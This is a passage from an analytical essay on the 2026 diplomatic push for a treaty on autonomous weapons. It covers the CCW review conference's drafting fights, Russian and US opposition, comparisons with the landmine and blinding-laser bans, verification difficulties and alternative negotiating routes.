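Accessibility is a better reason. Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office said in August that autonomous functions were becoming cheaper and easier to add to existing weapons, UN Geneva reported. An army that has built its units around such weapons loses much more by renouncing them than one that has never owned them, so a ban gets harder to agree on every year. A treaty would do less about armed groups, which can't join it. It also couldn't take cheap civilian computers, like those in the Russian drones, off the market, but it could forbid its parties to build or export the finished weapons.

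Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that a treaty would carry more weight than voluntary measures because it would set clear obligations against which others could hold its parties to account. If a commander today launches a drone whose behaviour nobody on his staff can predict, and it kills a family, a prosecutor might have to show that he was reckless about civilians. If a treaty banned the weapon and his country had made using it a crime, the prosecutor would mainly have to show that he knew what he was launching. Without that criminal law, the treaty would help the prosecutor much less.

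### The appeals by Guterres and the Red Cross

Türk joined a campaign that others had led. On 25 August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric, the Red Cross president, renewed their October 2023 call for a binding instrument by 2026. They warned that the world was dangerously close to crossing "a moral red line". By then states had no realistic chance of finishing a treaty that year. The two leaders asked them to begin negotiating one, and called the November conference the "clearest path available".

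Some coverage obscures this retreat. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations. But in May 2025 he and Spoljaric were still calling for states to conclude an instrument by 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

Türk added little to the content of the proposed treaty, since his two bans are close to the Red Cross's. But a human rights official can raise the use of these weapons outside war. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) lists peaceful assembly, privacy and the right to a remedy among the rights at stake, alongside the right to life. An armed police drone over a demonstration could keep people at home without firing, and a treaty that applied only in armed conflict wouldn't cover it.

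The CCW is a difficult place to make this point. The General Assembly's consultations in New York in May 2025 concentrated on human rights, ethics and other issues that had received less attention in Geneva, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The CCW's expert group adopted its final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States had cut every mention of law other than humanitarian law from the text, along with mentions of ethics, predictability and explainability. Türk's November appeal relied on nearly all of these.

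### Is existing law enough?

In papers for the CCW's experts in 2018, the United States argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties and that governments should encourage such technology rather than stigmatise it. Russia has argued in its own papers for the experts that humanitarian law already applies in full and needs no adapting, and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control.

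Their argument is stronger than campaigners tend to admit. Humanitarian law already forbids sending a drone into a crowded town if it can't tell soldiers from civilians. A new ban would therefore either repeat existing law or outlaw attacks that are lawful now, including some that might spare civilians.

The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that humanitarian law restricts these weapons but "does not provide all the answers". It adds that new rules would give developers clarity and save them costly redesigns. A treaty could specify how much human control is enough. Without one, one army's lawyers might let a drone search for targets for ten minutes and another's might allow the same drone six hours, and both could cite the duty to take feasible precautions.

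States have also banned practices that were lawful when done carefully. Before 1997, an army could legally lay anti-personnel mines in a fenced and marked field far from any village. The states that joined the landmine convention gave up even this use, because so few minefields met those conditions. Türk's proposed ban on weapons that target people would likewise forbid some attacks that would have harmed no civilians.

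If existing law were enough, Russia and the United States should have little to lose by writing it into a treaty. But a government may reasonably worry about how foreign courts will interpret a new text in twenty years, and it may also want the weapons. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Cheating, and enemies who don't sign

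Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical and differ only in software. An army could install the autonomous software the night before a battle and delete it before an inspection. It would also be reluctant to show anyone its targeting code, because an enemy who read it would learn how to fool the drone.

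Supporters can reply that most of the law of war, including the ban on shooting prisoners, works without inspectors. Investigators gather evidence afterwards, and autonomous weapons could leave more of it than soldiers do, especially if a treaty required armies to keep mission files. Ukrainian officials reported finding targeting code in the Russian drone, for example, though an army that expected investigators would be unlikely to leave such code unencrypted. Such investigations might expose a state that used banned weapons repeatedly over months, but not one that was keeping them for a major war.

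A more serious problem is that one side might comply while the other doesn't. Both armies in Ukraine jam each other's radio links, and a piloted drone that loses its link may be useless while an autonomous one carries on. If Poland had renounced drones that find and attack soldiers without human control and Russia hadn't, Polish troops could die as a result.

Türk's bans would still let Poland use well-understood autonomous weapons against radars, drones and probably tanks, but not against infantry. That is a substantial sacrifice, since the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

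A treaty could avoid the problem by taking effect only once the main military powers had joined. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has a similar condition and is still not in force. Human Rights Watch argued in 2023 that disarmament treaties can influence states that never join. That is true of some treaties, but it may offer little reassurance to a general whose soldiers are under fire.

### Landmines and blinding lasers

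Readers of Türk's appeals are likely to compare the treaty he wants on autonomous weapons with the landmine convention, though he did not offer the convention as a model when he praised it in June.

The 75 percent fall in casualties that he cited looks high. Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual count, recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999, or roughly 9,100 a year, and 4,710 in 2022, a fall of about half. The real fall may have been larger, because the early counts missed more people. The convention also wasn't the only cause, since some wars ended and donors paid for clearance, although the convention encouraged that funding.

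The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. The convention still saved many lives, partly because most of its members had no pressing need for mines and partly because the stigma discouraged some non-members from using them. The United States hardly used them for two decades after 1997, though it began supplying them to Ukraine in 2024.

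Recent withdrawals from the landmine convention, which Reuters mentioned in its report on the August appeal, are a bad sign for any similar treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. They had kept to the ban while doing so carried little risk. An autonomous weapon is probably more useful than a mine to a country that feels threatened, so a treaty banning some of them could lose the same members even sooner. The landmine convention is decent evidence that a treaty can protect civilians without the great powers, but it does little to show that one would hold along Russia's border, where armies have most reason to want autonomous weapons.

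Blinding lasers are in some ways a closer precedent. The CCW's parties banned them in the 1990s, before anyone had used them in battle, under the same consensus rule that governs the talks on autonomous weapons. According to Arab News, a UN official urged diplomats at an early meeting on autonomous weapons to follow that example. But armies gave up little by accepting the laser ban, because they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. And if Gisel is right that armies already have autonomous weapons on the battlefield, it is too late to ban them before their first use.

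### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November

On the conference's first morning, Russia objected to the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. States never formally adopted an agenda, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official whom Deen interviewed, and they talked informally all week to get around the Russian veto. Türk's call for a treaty still had wide support. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, and by the middle of the week 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

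That is a campaign's count, but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss broadcaster's website swissinfo, which also put the number at nearly 100. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its parties. Support seems to have grown quickly. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) counted 42 states that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft in September 2025, and more than 70 a year later. Those states had not necessarily asked for a binding text, so these two counts are not quite comparable with the 98.

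The United States, like Russia, resisted binding rules, and it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted them. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. It was published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

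| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
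| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia refused Friday's draft even though it would mostly have codified humanitarian law, which Russia says is sufficient. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Supporters of a treaty, including Brazil and Austria, gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

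Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then report. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the group will recommend whether the text should be binding. A binding protocol would therefore need consensus twice, first among the experts and then at a meeting of the CCW's parties.

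These accounts quote only fragments of the adopted decision. Løvold and Rauf quote the same words, Politico also quotes "elaborate", and none of the fragments mentions a legally binding instrument. The full official text would show whether the decision refers to the experts' September report or to human control, and a lawyer should read it before relying on any summary.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass "half full or half empty". The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

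Earlier mandates give some support to the Swiss view. In 2021 states told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. Now the group is to produce the instrument itself. That is progress, but it took five years, and states were already using the word "elaborate" in 2021.

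### What Türk asked for and what he got

Türk wanted states to agree urgently on a treaty, but in November 2026 they decided to spend two more years working on a text that may not be legally binding.

Neither of the bans Türk wants appears in the reported decision, which no longer provides for any prohibitions. His proposed ban on weapons that users can't understand and predict is in a particularly weak position, because language on predictability and explainability had already been cut from the experts' report. The experts could put both bans into the instrument, but any party could take them out.

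A requirement for human judgement has better prospects. The experts' draft already called for it, and even Russia accepts some human control as long as each state chooses the method. But if each state can choose, the requirement might not change what any army does.

Türk did not secure limits on the use of autonomous weapons in policing. Stanciuc reports that the instrument will fall under international humanitarian law, so it is unlikely to limit what police or border guards may do in peacetime. States also left the instrument's legal status open, and accountability depends on that status because nobody can be prosecuted for breaking a guideline.

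None of these reports quotes Türk on the result, though he may have commented elsewhere. The verdict came from Nakamitsu, speaking for the UN's disarmament office, and the expression of regret came from the Red Cross.

### Routes around the veto

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, for resolution 78/241, which confirmed that autonomous weapons must respect the laws of war. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up the New York consultations. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a further text by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions.

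More states voted for these resolutions than support a treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution while opposing binding rules, and then voted against the 2025 text. A vote on a mandate to negotiate would be a much better test of support for a treaty than any of these votes. The committee returns to the subject every autumn, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to declare at that year's session that they intended to start negotiations urgently.

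Assembly resolutions don't bind states, but the Assembly can adopt a treaty and open it for signature. It did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. A treaty made through the Assembly could also cover police use, so it would suit Türk better than a CCW protocol.

Willing states could instead negotiate on their own. Canada, disappointed by a weak CCW protocol on mines, began the landmine talks in October 1996, and states signed the convention fourteen months later. Norway led a similar effort, the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Rauf thinks a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the pro-treaty states are willing to act. Løvold thinks those states must already look outside the CCW.

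States could negotiate both a CCW text and a separate treaty. Russia and the United States would stay out of a separate treaty, but a CCW text that both countries accept may contain no bans. A separate treaty would still bind the many countries that are more likely to buy autonomous weapons than to invent them, and manufacturers would lose those customers.
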